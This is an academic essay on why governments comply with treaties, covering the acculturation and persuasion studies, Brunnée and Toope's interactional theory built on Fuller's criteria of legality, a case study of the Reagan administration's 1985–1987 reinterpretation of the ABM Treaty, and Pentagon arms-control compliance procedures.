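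The files show that British officials worried about embarrassment and about which states Britain would be grouped with, as acculturation predicts. They also show the limits of acculturation. After the text was adopted, the Home Office resisted ratification for years because of its commitments under extradition agreements, even after 38 states had joined, and Britain did not accede until 1970. Shawcross also wrote that he personally thought the expected criticism was justified, so he seems to have been at least partly persuaded. British officials had accepted the ban on genocide all along, so the case concerns their attitude to a treaty more than to the norm.

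Johnston's *Social States* (2008) is a harder test, because it deals with security and with a government that had long distrusted international institutions. He studied Chinese diplomacy between 1980 and 2000 through interviews, official statements and the writings of Chinese specialists, and looked separately for mimicry, social influence and persuasion. In 1980 China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, and its government then developed the expert staff and working methods that other members had. Johnston treated much of this early change as mimicry by newcomers learning how to take part.

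Social influence is clearest in China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so a ban threatened to lock in its disadvantage. Johnston found no threat or payment large enough to explain the decision. He attributed it largely to Chinese leaders' concern for their image as a responsible major power, which would have suffered if they had blocked a treaty with such wide support. China had not ratified the treaty when Johnston's book appeared.

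To study persuasion, Johnston looked at the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue in the Asia-Pacific that began in 1994. The Chinese officials who handled it at first suspected that other states would use it against China. Over several years they came to defend the forum and to describe security as something states could build together, including in discussions inside China. This is some of the best evidence that taking part in an institution can change what officials believe, although foreign researchers did not have full access to the internal files. The change was also concentrated among a fairly small group of specialists, who did not control the armed forces.

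European institutions ought to provide even better evidence, since their officials meet constantly and share much of their political culture. Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) introduced a set of studies that looked for such evidence. He distinguished officials who learn to play the role an institution expects from those who come to believe its norms are right. The studies found both, but the effects were uneven and often weaker than the contributors had expected, and national influences frequently mattered more. *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe* (Beyers, 2005) examined national officials on the EU Council's working groups and found that more contact with European colleagues did not reliably lead them to take a more European view of their job.

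*Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) tests whether working in an international institution changes officials' views. Hooghe chose the European Commission, the EU's executive, as the most favorable case because its senior officials work full-time for a supranational body, often for decades, and have a professional interest in its power. She used surveys of top officials from 1996 and 2002, with roughly 200 responses in all. If the Commission changed its staff's views, longer-serving officials should have supported supranational norms more strongly. Support was high, but officials' experiences in their own countries explained it better than their time in the Commission did, so many had apparently formed their views before they joined.

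This finding shows why researchers shouldn't assume that a treaty produced the commitment they see among officials in its treaty body. But it doesn't refute Johnston. Commission officials had usually formed a view of European integration before they were hired, whereas Chinese diplomats had little experience of multilateral security talks before they joined them. People are probably easier to persuade about a subject on which they don't yet have an opinion.

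### Telling the mechanisms apart, and combining them

Coercion, persuasion and acculturation all change states' conduct, so we can't tell from the change alone which one caused it. Goodman and Jinks made this point in 2005 and proposed decoupling, a gap between a state's laws and its practice, as a clue. Persuaded officials should have changed both, so a persistent gap counts against persuasion and in favor of acculturation.

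That inference is reasonable, but it rules out only one rival explanation. The same gap would appear if a government signed a treaty to qualify for aid and the donor checked only for the signature, or if a government believed in the rule but couldn't train its police. To distinguish acculturation from these cases, a researcher would need to show that the government was offered no material reward and had the means to comply, or find private discussions like the British ones. Goodman and Jinks also conceded that social pressure works because people experience it as a cost. The line between acculturation and coercion then depends on whether the cost is social or material, but a damaged reputation can easily lead to lost trade.

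Koh and Alvarez asked for detailed case studies and more attention to variables such as bureaucratic politics, leadership and a state's position in the world. Goodman and Jinks agreed that such work was necessary, but answered that these variables only affect how strong a mechanism is. They added that a researcher who examined a hundred constitutions one at a time might miss how similar they had become.

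The mechanisms may also undercut one another. Gneezy and Rustichini's field experiment, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), followed ten Israeli day-care centers for twenty weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centers roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt an obligation to the staff, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

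Goodman and Jinks (2013), in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, applied this kind of concern to governments. They were responding to Risse, Ropp and Sikkink's influential spiral model, in which a repressive government moves through denial and tactical concessions to formal acceptance of human rights, and finally respects them in practice. The model draws on force, incentives, argument and practical help, on the assumption that they broadly reinforce each other. Goodman and Jinks called that assumption "empirically suspect". In their view, one mechanism can crowd out or strengthen another, and the order in which governments use them can matter.

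Koh's advice to combine sanctions on China with citizens' exchanges relies on the same assumption. If sanctions convince Chinese officials that human rights are a tool foreign governments use against China, the exchanges are less likely to persuade them. Material incentives could also make persuasion easier, since a government that reforms to get a trade deal may appoint officials who come to believe in the reforms.

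There is much less evidence that this happens to governments than to parents. In *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2021) reviewed claims that human rights pressure backfires, focusing on the claim that governments switch to abuses that are harder to see. They re-examined two prominent findings of this sort and judged the evidence weak in both, because a fall in one abuse and a rise in another don't show that the first caused the second. Their criticism doesn't apply to the subtler possibility that a payment or a threat changes how officials think about a rule. To test that, a researcher would need to know what the officials thought of the rule before the payment or threat was made.

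## What makes a rule bind as law rather than as custom or policy?

Koh, Goodman and Jinks ask how a government comes to follow a rule that already exists. The international lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope ask the prior question of why a legal rule should influence officials in a way that other rules don't. Governments also follow customs, such as sending condolences when a foreign head of state dies, and policies, such as holding their aid budgets at a chosen share of national income. If they stop, other governments may be offended or disappointed, but nobody accuses them of acting unlawfully.

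Lawyers have long had trouble explaining what distinguishes law from custom or policy. Under the standard test, which the International Court of Justice applied in 1969, a general practice becomes customary international law when states follow it in the belief that the law requires it. Beliefs are hard to prove, so lawyers usually presume the belief once the practice is consistent and widespread enough. Brunnée and Toope found this unsatisfying because widespread practice alone can't distinguish a legal rule from a social one (*Interactional international law*, 2011).

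Brunnée and Toope answer this question by combining constructivism with the work of Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher. They set out an early version in *International Law and Constructivism* (2000) and developed it in a book, *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010). They call the theory interactional because it traces legal obligation to the way states, organizations and individuals deal with one another through rules.

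### Why a signature is not enough

The theory has three parts. People must share some understanding that a subject needs rules, and roughly what those rules should be. The rules must also meet certain criteria of legality, such as being clear and public. Finally, there must be a continuing practice of legality, in which officials and others apply, argue about and defend the rules in ways that also meet the criteria. Brunnée and Toope argue that when all three are present, people come to regard the law as legitimate and feel committed to it. They define obligation as this internalized commitment, not as a duty imposed from outside and backed by a penalty.

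Consent, which many lawyers would give as the reason a treaty binds a state, settles when the treaty formally applies but doesn't explain why officials who had no part in the signing should later feel bound by it. Brunnée and Toope point out that treaties serve different purposes. Some record an existing understanding or extend it slightly. Others mainly set up meetings and procedures through which the parties can make law later. Negotiators also sometimes write down a rule that few governments really accept, hoping that agreement will form around it. In that last case, states sign well before they feel obligated. If they then have little to do with one another under the treaty, the rule "will remain, or become, dead letter".

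Fuller's idea of reciprocity explains why later conduct matters so much. He argued that a government can expect citizens to observe its published rules only if they can expect the government to apply those rules. Brunnée and Toope think this fits international law especially well because states both make the rules and are subject to them. A government that takes a treaty seriously relies on the others to do the same.

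### Fuller's eight criteria

Fuller introduced his criteria through an imaginary king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The examples below apply the criteria to an invented treaty on cod fishing.

| Criterion | What it requires | A treaty rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | The rule covers a class of conduct | A council decides boat by boat who may fish, using no common standard |
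| Promulgation | Those affected can find out what the rule is | The catch limits are in a secret annex |
| Non-retroactivity | The rule applies to future conduct | A limit adopted in June makes January's catch a breach |
| Clarity | People can tell what it permits and forbids | Parties must fish "in a suitable manner" |
| Non-contradiction | It doesn't require and forbid the same act | Crews must land every fish they catch and may not land young fish |
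| Realistic demands | People are able to obey it | No net may ever catch another species by accident |
| Constancy | It stays fairly stable over time | The limit changes every few days |
| Congruence | Officials act in line with the rule | Inspectors routinely ignore catches above the published limit |

A rule only needs to meet the criteria substantially, so an occasional vague word doesn't disqualify it. *International Law and the Practice of Legality* (Brunnée and Toope, 2018) shows that the general law of treaties already builds in most of the criteria. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaties are written and registered, which makes them public, and they normally don't apply to past events. Rules on successive treaties deal with contradictions. Generality is harder to secure, because states can stay out of a treaty, exempt themselves from parts of it or withdraw.

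Brunnée and Toope apply the list to the responsibility to protect, the idea that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. The 2005 UN World Summit endorsed the idea, and it had growing support around the world, but they concluded that it was still a social norm, not law. It did well on some criteria. The summit tied it to international crimes, which are fairly clear and stable, and giving the decision to the Security Council kept it consistent with the existing rules on force. But the Council was to decide case by case, it has few members, and five of them can veto its decisions, which weakened clarity, constancy and generality. International action also didn't match the norm. They thought guidelines on when to use force would have helped by making the Council apply a common standard to each case.

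Later events fit this diagnosis fairly well. In March 2011 the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, but Russia and China then vetoed resolutions on Syria. Better drafting may not have changed this. The veto makes the rule less general, but it reflects what the five permanent members would accept, and a rule without it might never have been adopted.

One can judge seven of the criteria largely by reading a rule and its history. The eighth, congruence, depends on what officials do after the rule is made. Brunnée and Toope build their third element, the practice of legality, on congruence. This practice includes more than compliance. A government also helps maintain the rule as law when it protests another's breach, gives a court a reasoned interpretation or argues openly for an exception.

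### Rules that decay and texts that gain force

The theory implies that a well-drafted, ratified rule will weaken if nobody applies or defends it, and that a text without clear legal force can become binding if people consistently use it as a legal standard. Brunnée and Toope argue that such "soft" norms sometimes create more obligation than formal ones. Their book tests these ideas on the climate regime, the ban on torture and the rules on the use of force.

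The climate regime began with a framework convention in 1992, which set broad aims, regular meetings and reporting duties but no binding limits on emissions. The people who worked within it wanted very different things. They included delegates defending their governments' positions, environmental campaigners, businesses with money at stake, scientists, and advocates for poorer countries. According to Brunnée and Toope, they shared a kind of expertise, since they knew the technical and legal language, enough of the science, and the main issues in the negotiations. This made them a community of practice, a group whose members understand what they are doing together and why, even when they disagree about what should come of it.

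Within this community, the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities became very influential. It holds that every state has a duty to protect the climate but that richer states should do more. Lawyers disagree about its exact legal status, but Brunnée and Toope found that it still shaped how the regime developed, because governments came to use it in framing their interests and judging one another's arguments.

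The principle's legal status is uncertain, but it has lasted longer than some of the binding treaty limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 followed the principle by setting emission limits only for industrialized countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, which had accepted a limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead called for every party to submit its own plan, but it kept the principle and added a reference to national circumstances.

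This is roughly what Brunnée and Toope would expect, but a simpler explanation is that developing countries, a large majority of the parties, benefit from the principle and so had good reason to insist on it. Despite the strong practice, global emissions kept rising for most of this period. Brunnée and Toope described the regime's procedures as resilient and its substantive rules as works in progress. The case is good evidence that regular legal practice can keep a negotiation and its vocabulary going among people who disagree, but weak evidence that it makes governments do something expensive.

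### How the theory differs from Koh's

Koh looks mainly at whether someone has turned a rule into domestic law or procedure, and less at its content. Brunnée and Toope look at the quality of the rule and at what all its users do with it. They would ask whether the rule on returning refugees was clear enough to guide a coast guard, and whether other governments protested when the United States read it narrowly.

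Brunnée and Toope also object to treating internalization as the final stage of a norm's development. They complain that in accounts such as Finnemore and Sikkink's, law is often presented as proof that a norm has been absorbed and will stay in place. In their view, even a stable norm is stable only because people keep supporting it.

The two theories predict different outcomes when a treaty weakens abroad. Suppose most parties to our fishing treaty stop enforcing the limits and stop justifying themselves, but one country still has the limits in a statute and a ministry that applies it. Koh would expect the statute and the ministry to hold the government to the rule for some time. Brunnée and Toope would expect the country's officials to feel less and less obliged, because the reciprocity behind the rule is gone. Both could be right at different times, with the statute and the ministry slowing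 a decline that begins abroad. Treaty designers can therefore use national legislation as a backstop, but it can't replace regular dealings among the parties.

### The 2011 symposium and later criticism

The journal *International Theory* published a symposium on the book in 2011, which ended with Brunnée and Toope's reply to three commentators, *History, mystery, and mastery* (2011). One of the commentators, the political scientist Reus-Smit, observed in *Obligation through Practice* (2011) that studies which genuinely combine international law and international relations are rare, despite many calls for them. He had earlier criticized theories that based legal obligation on consent, sanctions or discourse, because they ended up relying on the legitimacy of the whole system, which they couldn't explain. Brunnée and Toope's theory raises a similar question. If officials feel bound because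 they take part in a practice of legality, why did they join it, and why do they stay?

Brunnée and Toope's 2018 article offers a partial answer, which is that people learn the standards of legal argument by taking part in it and maintain those standards by using them. Brunnée and Toope assume that new circumstances or successful campaigns can start change, and they say they aren't offering a complete theory of social change. That limit is reasonable, but it leaves the theory better at explaining how a working treaty continues to bind than how a new one comes to bind.

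Dunoff (2011) put the question in his title, *What is the purpose of international law?*, to the authors. In their introduction to the symposium, they answer modestly that law should let people pursue their own ends while being guided by common rules. This allows governments with opposed values to share a legal system. It also means that a treaty can work well as law and still fail to achieve what its drafters intended.

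Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, wrote an essay for the symposium called *The mystery of legal obligation*. He objects more broadly to attempts to explain law through social science. According to Roth-Isigkeit's *The blinkered discipline?* (2017), Koskenniemi fears that once scholars define law by whether it works, it can no longer be used to criticize what powerful states do. He accused constructivists of turning towards "instrumental effect and managerial control". He wanted lawyers to keep a formal idea of validity, under which a rule is law whether or not anyone finds it useful.

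Brunnée and Toope share his dislike of theories that make law a tool of policy. But they argue that formal validity gives weak states little protection, because a powerful government can get a bad rule adopted through the proper procedure. They think requirements such as clarity and congruence protect weak states better.

Roth-Isigkeit sided with Koskenniemi and added an objection that is harder to answer, which is that Fuller's criteria come from outside the legal system and any cooperative practice could meet them. A chess club's rules can be general, public, clear, stable and faithfully applied, but nobody would call them law. This objection seriously weakens the claim that the criteria explain what distinguishes law. It matters less for the study of compliance, because if clear and faithfully applied rules create a sense of obligation in a chess club as well, that is still a reason to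 write treaties that way.

Relying on shared understandings also raises a problem of power. A review of the book, *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2012), cited the philosopher Will Kymlicka's criticism of Michael Walzer, who had tried to base morality on what a society's members already share. A similar doubt applies to international law, where strong states have more influence over what counts as shared. Brunnée and Toope answer that influential norms need broad participation, and that the criteria of legality restrain even strong states. They point out that after September 2001 some officials and lawyers tried to establish a legal doctrine of "preventive war", which would have allowed attacks on threats that had not yet formed, but other states rejected it.

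The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, and most international lawyers thought the invasion illegal. If congruence between rules and official action is a condition of law, a breach on that scale ought to count heavily against the ban on force's status as law. Brunnée and Toope reply that a rule can survive violations as long as others work to uphold it, and that only widespread failure to respect and defend it erodes it. The American government justified the invasion to the Security Council mainly by citing the Council's earlier resolutions, which suggests it still recognized the ban. But Brunnée and Toope don't say how many violations a rule can survive, or how much it matters who commits them. A defender of the theory could therefore describe a rule as either damaged or upheld after almost any single breach.

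## Did absorbed treaty norms decide the ABM Treaty dispute of 1985–1987?

In October 1985, the Reagan administration announced that the 1972 ABM Treaty permitted weapons tests that American officials had previously said it prohibited. The administration never officially acted on the new reading, and the Clinton administration abandoned it in 1993. Koh presents the episode as a case of transnational legal process. It is a hard test of his theory because it concerns arms control, and harder still because the president himself wanted the weapons.

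The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted weapons that shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) explained the reasoning behind the treaty. Each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, so neither had a reason to strike first. If either country had built a national missile defense, it would have weakened that deterrent and pushed the other to build more missiles. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two small defended sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

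### What the treaty said about weapons nobody had built

Article II(1) defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", followed by the words "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Article V(1), each party promises not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. In 1972, lasers and particle beams that could destroy missiles were only ideas. Lawyers later disagreed about whether the ban on developing and testing space-based systems covered these weapons.

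On the narrow reading, the treaty banned developing and testing a laser weapon in space. On the broad reading, a country could do both but could not deploy the weapon without a further agreement. The names are confusing because the narrow reading prohibits more; "narrow" refers to what governments may do. Both sides agreed that the treaty allowed research and tests of fixed land-based systems at agreed ranges, and that it forbade testing ordinary interceptor missiles in space.

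The third text, Agreed Statement D, makes the treaty harder to interpret. The heads of the two delegations initialed it on the day of the signing. It provides that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" are created, the parties will discuss specific limits on them and agree to those limits by amending the treaty. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the parties meet their obligation under Article III not to deploy ABM systems outside the permitted sites.

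Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, used the treaty's text to defend the narrow reading. Article II defines an ABM system by its function, and the phrase after the comma only describes what such systems were made of in 1972. The word "currently" would be pointless if the list were closed. Harbour's best evidence is Statement D, which calls the future weapons "ABM systems". If the drafters used that term for weapons nobody had invented, the same term in Article V(1) should cover them too. John Rhinelander, the legal adviser to the American negotiators, also argued from what each side stood to gain. The Soviet Union was good at building existing systems in large numbers, while the United States was ahead in new technology. He argued that it would be absurd for the Soviets to have accepted a permanent ban on existing systems and left the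 Americans free to test new ones.

The case for the broad reading starts from the apparent redundancy of Statement D. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, pointed out that if "ABM system" already includes future weapons, Article III already forbids their deployment and the statement adds nothing. But if the treaty covers only the technology of 1972, the statement extends the ban on deployment, though not the ban on testing, to new technology. Irish thought the negotiations also supported the broad reading. The Soviets first refused to discuss exotic weapons, then rejected an American clause against deploying "other devices", and finally proposed the language that became Statement D. If the two governments understood the text differently, each was bound only by the minimum that both had accepted.

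Supporters of the narrow reading had a partial answer. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on keeping the option to develop and test fixed land-based lasers, so the treaty had to treat those differently from weapons in space. Harbour read Statement D as a check on that option, since the parties would have to negotiate before deploying any such laser, though Article III arguably served that purpose already. On the words alone, the narrow reading seems somewhat stronger, because it explains why Statement D uses the term "ABM systems". But Irish, who could not see the classified negotiating record, concluded that the broad reading was more plausible. A lawyer could defend either reading in good faith, so the text alone can't explain why the narrow one prevailed.

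### From a television interview to an act of Congress

Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on March 23, 1983, two years before the date Koh gives. He hoped to make nuclear missiles obsolete with a defense that would rely heavily on weapons in space. Officials said at first that SDI was a research program that would comply with the treaty. Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, traced the new reading to work in several government offices in late 1984 and 1985.

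On October 4, 1985, a committee chaired by the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, privately adopted the broad reading. Two days later McFarlane announced it on the television program *Meet the Press*. Abraham Sofaer, a former federal judge who had recently become the State Department's legal adviser, provided the legal support. Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, said the new reading would make the treaty "a dead letter".

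Reagan met his senior advisers on October 11. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, strongly supported the broad reading, while George Shultz, the secretary of state, reportedly hinted that he might resign. On October 14 Shultz announced a compromise. He said the broad reading was "fully justified" but moot, because SDI would stay within the narrow one. The administration had retreated in practice after eight days but kept its legal claim.

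The compromise did not settle the dispute. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense whose office had originated the broad reading, called the restraint temporary. According to press reports that Irish cited in 1986, the administration was preparing to use the broad reading unless Congress approved the SDI funding the administration wanted.

Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin, Democrats on the Armed Services Committee, insisted on seeing the classified negotiating record. In the spring of 1987 Nunn published a long study that rejected the broad reading on the basis of that record and the Senate's 1972 hearings. *The Treaty Power*, by Joseph Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, a Senate committee official, recounts that Sofaer had claimed the 1972 testimony supported the broad reading, but withdrew the claim and attributed the error to "young lawyers" on his staff. Biden and Ritch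 were leading opponents of Sofaer, but the hearing transcript supports their account of this.

Sofaer then relied more heavily on a constitutional argument. In March 1987 he told two Senate committees that the Senate consents to the treaty actually made, whatever explanations it has received. He qualified this in his May 1987 study, arguing that a president could depart from what an earlier administration had told the Senate unless that administration had clearly intended the explanation and senators had generally understood and relied on it. His critics called his argument the Sofaer Doctrine.

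Congress responded mainly through its control of spending. The defense authorization act for 1988 and 1989 barred spending on SDI tests other than those already announced, without settling which reading of the treaty was correct. Both branches agreed that the announced tests would fit the narrow reading. Trimble, in *The Constitutional Common Law of Treaty Interpretation*, describes a political compromise in which the administration followed the narrow reading and the Senate refrained from endorsing it in law. Biden's resolution endorsing the narrow reading passed the Foreign Relations Committee 11 to 8 but never came to a vote in the full Senate.

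The Senate returned to the constitutional question when Reagan needed its consent to the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-based missiles of intermediate range. It consented on May 27, 1988, by 93 votes to 5, on the condition that the United States interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared at the time. Under the condition, that understanding comes from the text and from authoritative statements by the executive branch, and a president needs new Senate consent or a statute to adopt a different reading.

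Biden and Ritch regarded the condition as a decisive defeat for the Sofaer Doctrine. Trimble read it more cautiously, and the text supports his reading. The committee's draft had presented these rules as principles that followed from the Constitution, but the full Senate deleted that language and confined the condition to the INF Treaty, so it did not directly affect the ABM Treaty. In 1993 the Clinton administration declared the narrow reading correct, and the executive branch thus gave up the legal claim as well.

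### Sofaer's defense

Sofaer's position was more respectable than its defeat suggests. *The Reinterpretation Debate and Constitutional Law* (Rostow, 1989) argues forcefully for it. Eugene Rostow had directed Reagan's arms control agency, so he was hardly neutral, but several of his points are hard to dismiss. He argued that a treaty is a contract between states, and that what American officials told senators in 1972 could not bind the Soviet Union. According to Henry Kissinger and other participants, the Soviets had said that neither side knew what future technology would make possible, so the treaty should leave the matter open. If that was their position, the narrow reading would have held the United States to a promise the Soviet Union had never made.

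Rostow also challenged the idea that the narrow reading was traditional, dating its first official appearance to 1979. Rhinelander later rejected Sofaer's reading, but in 1973 he had given almost exactly the same one to a meeting of international lawyers, telling them that the treaty prohibited deploying future systems but not developing and testing them.

Other evidence weighs against Sofaer. According to Trimble, executive officials told the Senate in 1972 that the treaty banned testing exotic systems in space, though Rostow dismissed the main exchange on the subject as brief and unclear. Most senior members of the American delegation rejected the broad reading. Koplow noted that the only one who endorsed it, Paul Nitze, was also the only one with a post in the Reagan administration. Trimble's conclusion that Nunn and his allies had "thoroughly demolished" the administration's case is particularly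 useful because he thought Koplow and Biden undervalued the president's role in making foreign policy law.

By 1985 the Soviet Union publicly accepted the narrow reading. On October 19 its chief of staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, wrote in *Pravda* that the treaty banned all space-based systems, including future ones. This weakened the objection that the narrow reading would bind only the United States. Sofaer could still reply that the Soviets had said little on the subject until SDI gave them a reason to.

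Sofaer recalled in the Miller Center's *Abraham D. Sofaer Oral History* that Shultz had wanted a legal adviser who would take part in policy as it developed, not just comment on it from outside. An adviser in that position is likely to look for a lawful way to do what the president wants. That is a normal part of the job, and it doesn't show that Sofaer's reading of the treaty was insincere.

### Koh's explanation

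In Koh's account, Gerard Smith, arms control groups and a senator formed an epistemic community, Haas's term for a network of recognized experts. They argued in Congress and in public that the reinterpretation was unlawful, and they got the narrow reading fixed in American law and policy. The stages fit Koh's theory fairly well. McFarlane's announcement started the dispute. The hearings and Nunn's study then produced an interpretation, and the limit on test funding made it part of domestic law.

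If the theory is right, we should find officials routinely using the narrow reading before the dispute began, and people defending it who had little to gain. There is evidence of both. American law required the executive to send Congress an annual arms control impact statement after a review by several agencies. Biden and Ritch reported that the Reagan administration's early statements described the treaty in the narrow sense. Irish, who preferred the broad reading, also cited these statements as evidence of how experts commonly understood the treaty. On the second point, William Sims, a lawyer in Sofaer's office, resigned over the issue and later testified about it to the Senate.

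The term "epistemic community" fits less well. Smith and Rhinelander were experts, but so was Nitze, who had helped negotiate the same treaty and disagreed with them. The senators could vote as well as argue, and the advocacy groups had a political goal. It may be more accurate to call the group a coalition that included experts, whose authority came largely from having written the treaty.

### Money, rivalry, technology and allies

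If Congress was simply defending its own power, we would expect the outcome to depend on who controlled Congress and its budget, and senators to care more about their role in treaty-making than about missile defense. Much of the record fits this explanation. Congress passed its limit on tests after the Democrats won control of the Senate in the 1986 election, and the limit worked because it withheld money. Biden urged his colleagues to treat the constitutional issue as "paramount" over the arms control question, and a senator could vote for the 1988 condition without caring about the ABM Treaty.

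Rivalry between the branches can't explain the retreat of October 1985. Republicans then controlled the Senate, and eight days was too short for Congress to pass anything. Rivalry also doesn't explain where Congress drew the line in 1987. A Congress that only wanted to weaken the president, or thought SDI a waste, could have cut the program's total budget. Instead, it used a distinction from the treaty, separating tests that fit the narrow reading from those that did not.

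Another possibility is that the administration gave up almost nothing by showing restraint, because the technology wasn't ready. It would then have conceded the point easily and reopened it once the treaty began to obstruct real tests. The general in charge of SDI testified in 1985 that the first decisions to go beyond research would probably come in 1991. This suggests that Shultz's compromise gave up little, and it is the most serious objection to Koh's reading of 1985. It also raises the question of why anybody fought over the treaty so early. Irish plausibly suggests that the Defense Department wanted to stop Reagan from reaffirming the narrow reading at his November summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva. In a letter that leaked just before the summit, Weinberger urged Reagan to reject any such agreement.

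The narrow reading seems to have hindered SDI more in later years, though officials disagreed about how much. Perle maintained that it was already slowing the program. In May 1988 a Defense Department advisory panel complained that nothing was damaging SDI more than the argument over the two readings. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the broad reading would make research faster and cheaper. These were all supporters of SDI and had a reason to exaggerate, but if they were even partly right, the administration gave up something of value after 1987, though much less than a working defense. The treaty did not stop anyone in those years from fully testing a space weapon that was ready.

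If foreign pressure decided the dispute, concessions should have followed protests from abroad and come with reassurance to foreign governments. The allies seem to have mattered more here than the Soviets. Harbour attributed the 1985 retreat to dismay in Congress and among NATO allies, and to doubts inside the administration. Shultz announced the compromise in a speech to the North Atlantic Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries, which suggests that he wanted to calm them. Akhromeyev's article appeared five days later, so it can't have caused the retreat, although Soviet officials had been attacking SDI for months. The broad reading also had a drawback relevant to enforcement theory, since Perle conceded that it would free the Soviets to test such weapons too.

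No single explanation covers the whole period. In October 1985, allied protest, Shultz's resistance and the fact that the administration had little to lose by waiting are enough to explain the retreat, although the allies and Shultz were reacting to a departure from an accepted reading. In 1987 Congress used its control of money to enforce the narrow reading, which the treaty and its earlier interpretation had defined. An absorbed norm was therefore probably necessary to the outcome, but we can't say that it decided the dispute. Much of the norm's strength in the Senate came from a domestic rule about honest dealing between the executive and Congress, similar to how the outcome in Koh's story of the Haitian boat depended mostly on an American proclamation.

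The Reagan administration's treatment of the SALT II Treaty supports a modest role for law. The 1979 treaty limited long-range nuclear weapons, but the United States never ratified it. Reagan kept within its ceilings for five years, then denounced it and deliberately exceeded them. His administration claimed no right to do that with the ABM Treaty and instead looked for a reading that would make its plans lawful. The comparison is imperfect because the two treaties restricted different weapons, but it suggests that ratification made the ABM Treaty harder to ignore.

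### What the narrow reading could not prevent

The Senate's claim to a say in what treaties mean helped to protect the ABM Treaty from the Reagan administration's broad reading, but it later made the treaty harder for Clinton to adapt. In 1994 Congress required presidents to submit any agreement that modified the treaty for the Senate's consent. In 1996 the Clinton administration planned to sign two such agreements without seeking that consent. The Heritage Foundation, which had championed the broad reading, objected that the administration was bypassing the Senate.

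Some of the treaty's defenders were still active in this period. In *An ABM Olive Branch*, Graham, Rhinelander and Yereskovsky proposed an approach that they thought could make both the United States and Russia more secure. Thomas Graham had been Clinton's special representative for arms control, and Alexander Yereskovsky had worked on strategic defense in the Soviet foreign ministry. This group was more transnational than Sofaer's opponents, who had been mainly American.

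The absorbed norms did not keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Members of the House of Representatives sued to stop him, but a federal court dismissed the case. Congress had never passed a law barring a president from leaving the treaty, and the condition the Senate attached to the INF Treaty in 1988 covered only how that treaty was to be interpreted.

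Koh could answer that Bush obeyed the law, because he used the treaty's own exit clause and gave the required notice. General Royal Allison, one of the treaty's negotiators, had told the Senate in 1987 that a government that wanted to escape the treaty's limits should do so "frontally, not by skirting the issue". But the earlier dispute does not explain Bush's choice. He wanted to deploy a national missile defense, which both readings of the treaty forbade, so Sofaer's argument would not have helped him even if Congress had accepted it.

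The withdrawal therefore doesn't refute the claim that officials had absorbed the narrow reading, since they followed it for as long as the treaty lasted. But that claim can explain only how the United States read the treaty, because the norm that survived Reagan did not commit the country to remaining a party. Staying in would have required a commitment to mutual vulnerability itself, and Reagan's popularity when he promised an escape from it suggests that many Americans had never accepted that vulnerability.

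## Which officials keep a government within its treaties?

The fight over the ABM Treaty was unusual in drawing in a president, two cabinet secretaries and the Senate. Much more junior officials handle most treaty questions, which arise when a program manager wants to run a test, an agency wants to sign an agreement, or a police officer arrests a foreign national. For the government to comply, someone has to know that a treaty applies and be able to change what happens next. If Koh is right that bureaucracies absorb international rules, we should be able to see it in these routine cases.

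### How the Pentagon clears a weapons test

The US Defense Department's written procedure for arms control treaties, *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020), requires each military service or defense agency to name a manager for every agreement. The service or agency must ask for clearance before it begins research, a test, an exercise or an operation that reasonably raises a treaty question, and it must also ask if its staff are unsure whether they need clearance. The procedure replaced a January 2001 directive that had already provided for treaty managers and compliance review groups.

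The request goes to a compliance review group for the treaty concerned. The treaty manager chairs the group, and the general counsel, the policy office and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff each provide members. The general counsel's office interprets the treaty. The treaty manager then sends the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment a recommendation, the reasons for it and any separate views from other parts of the department. The under secretary can certify that the planned activity is consistent with the treaty.

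The procedure puts the burden on whoever wants to act and lets a dissenting office take its objection to the person who decides. But the directive gives no member of the group a formal veto. The under secretary who makes the decision is also responsible for buying weapons, and so has a strong interest in keeping programs moving.

Other staff do more routine work. According to the Department of Defense, a single Pentagon office manages all treaties on chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional arms. The U.S. Air Force (2019) listed computer-based modules and courses for its treaty compliance officers. The Department of Defense instruction *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) describes a program to prepare the department's sites for foreign inspectors. The under secretary for intelligence issued the instruction, which suggests that protecting secrets is a large part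 of the preparation.

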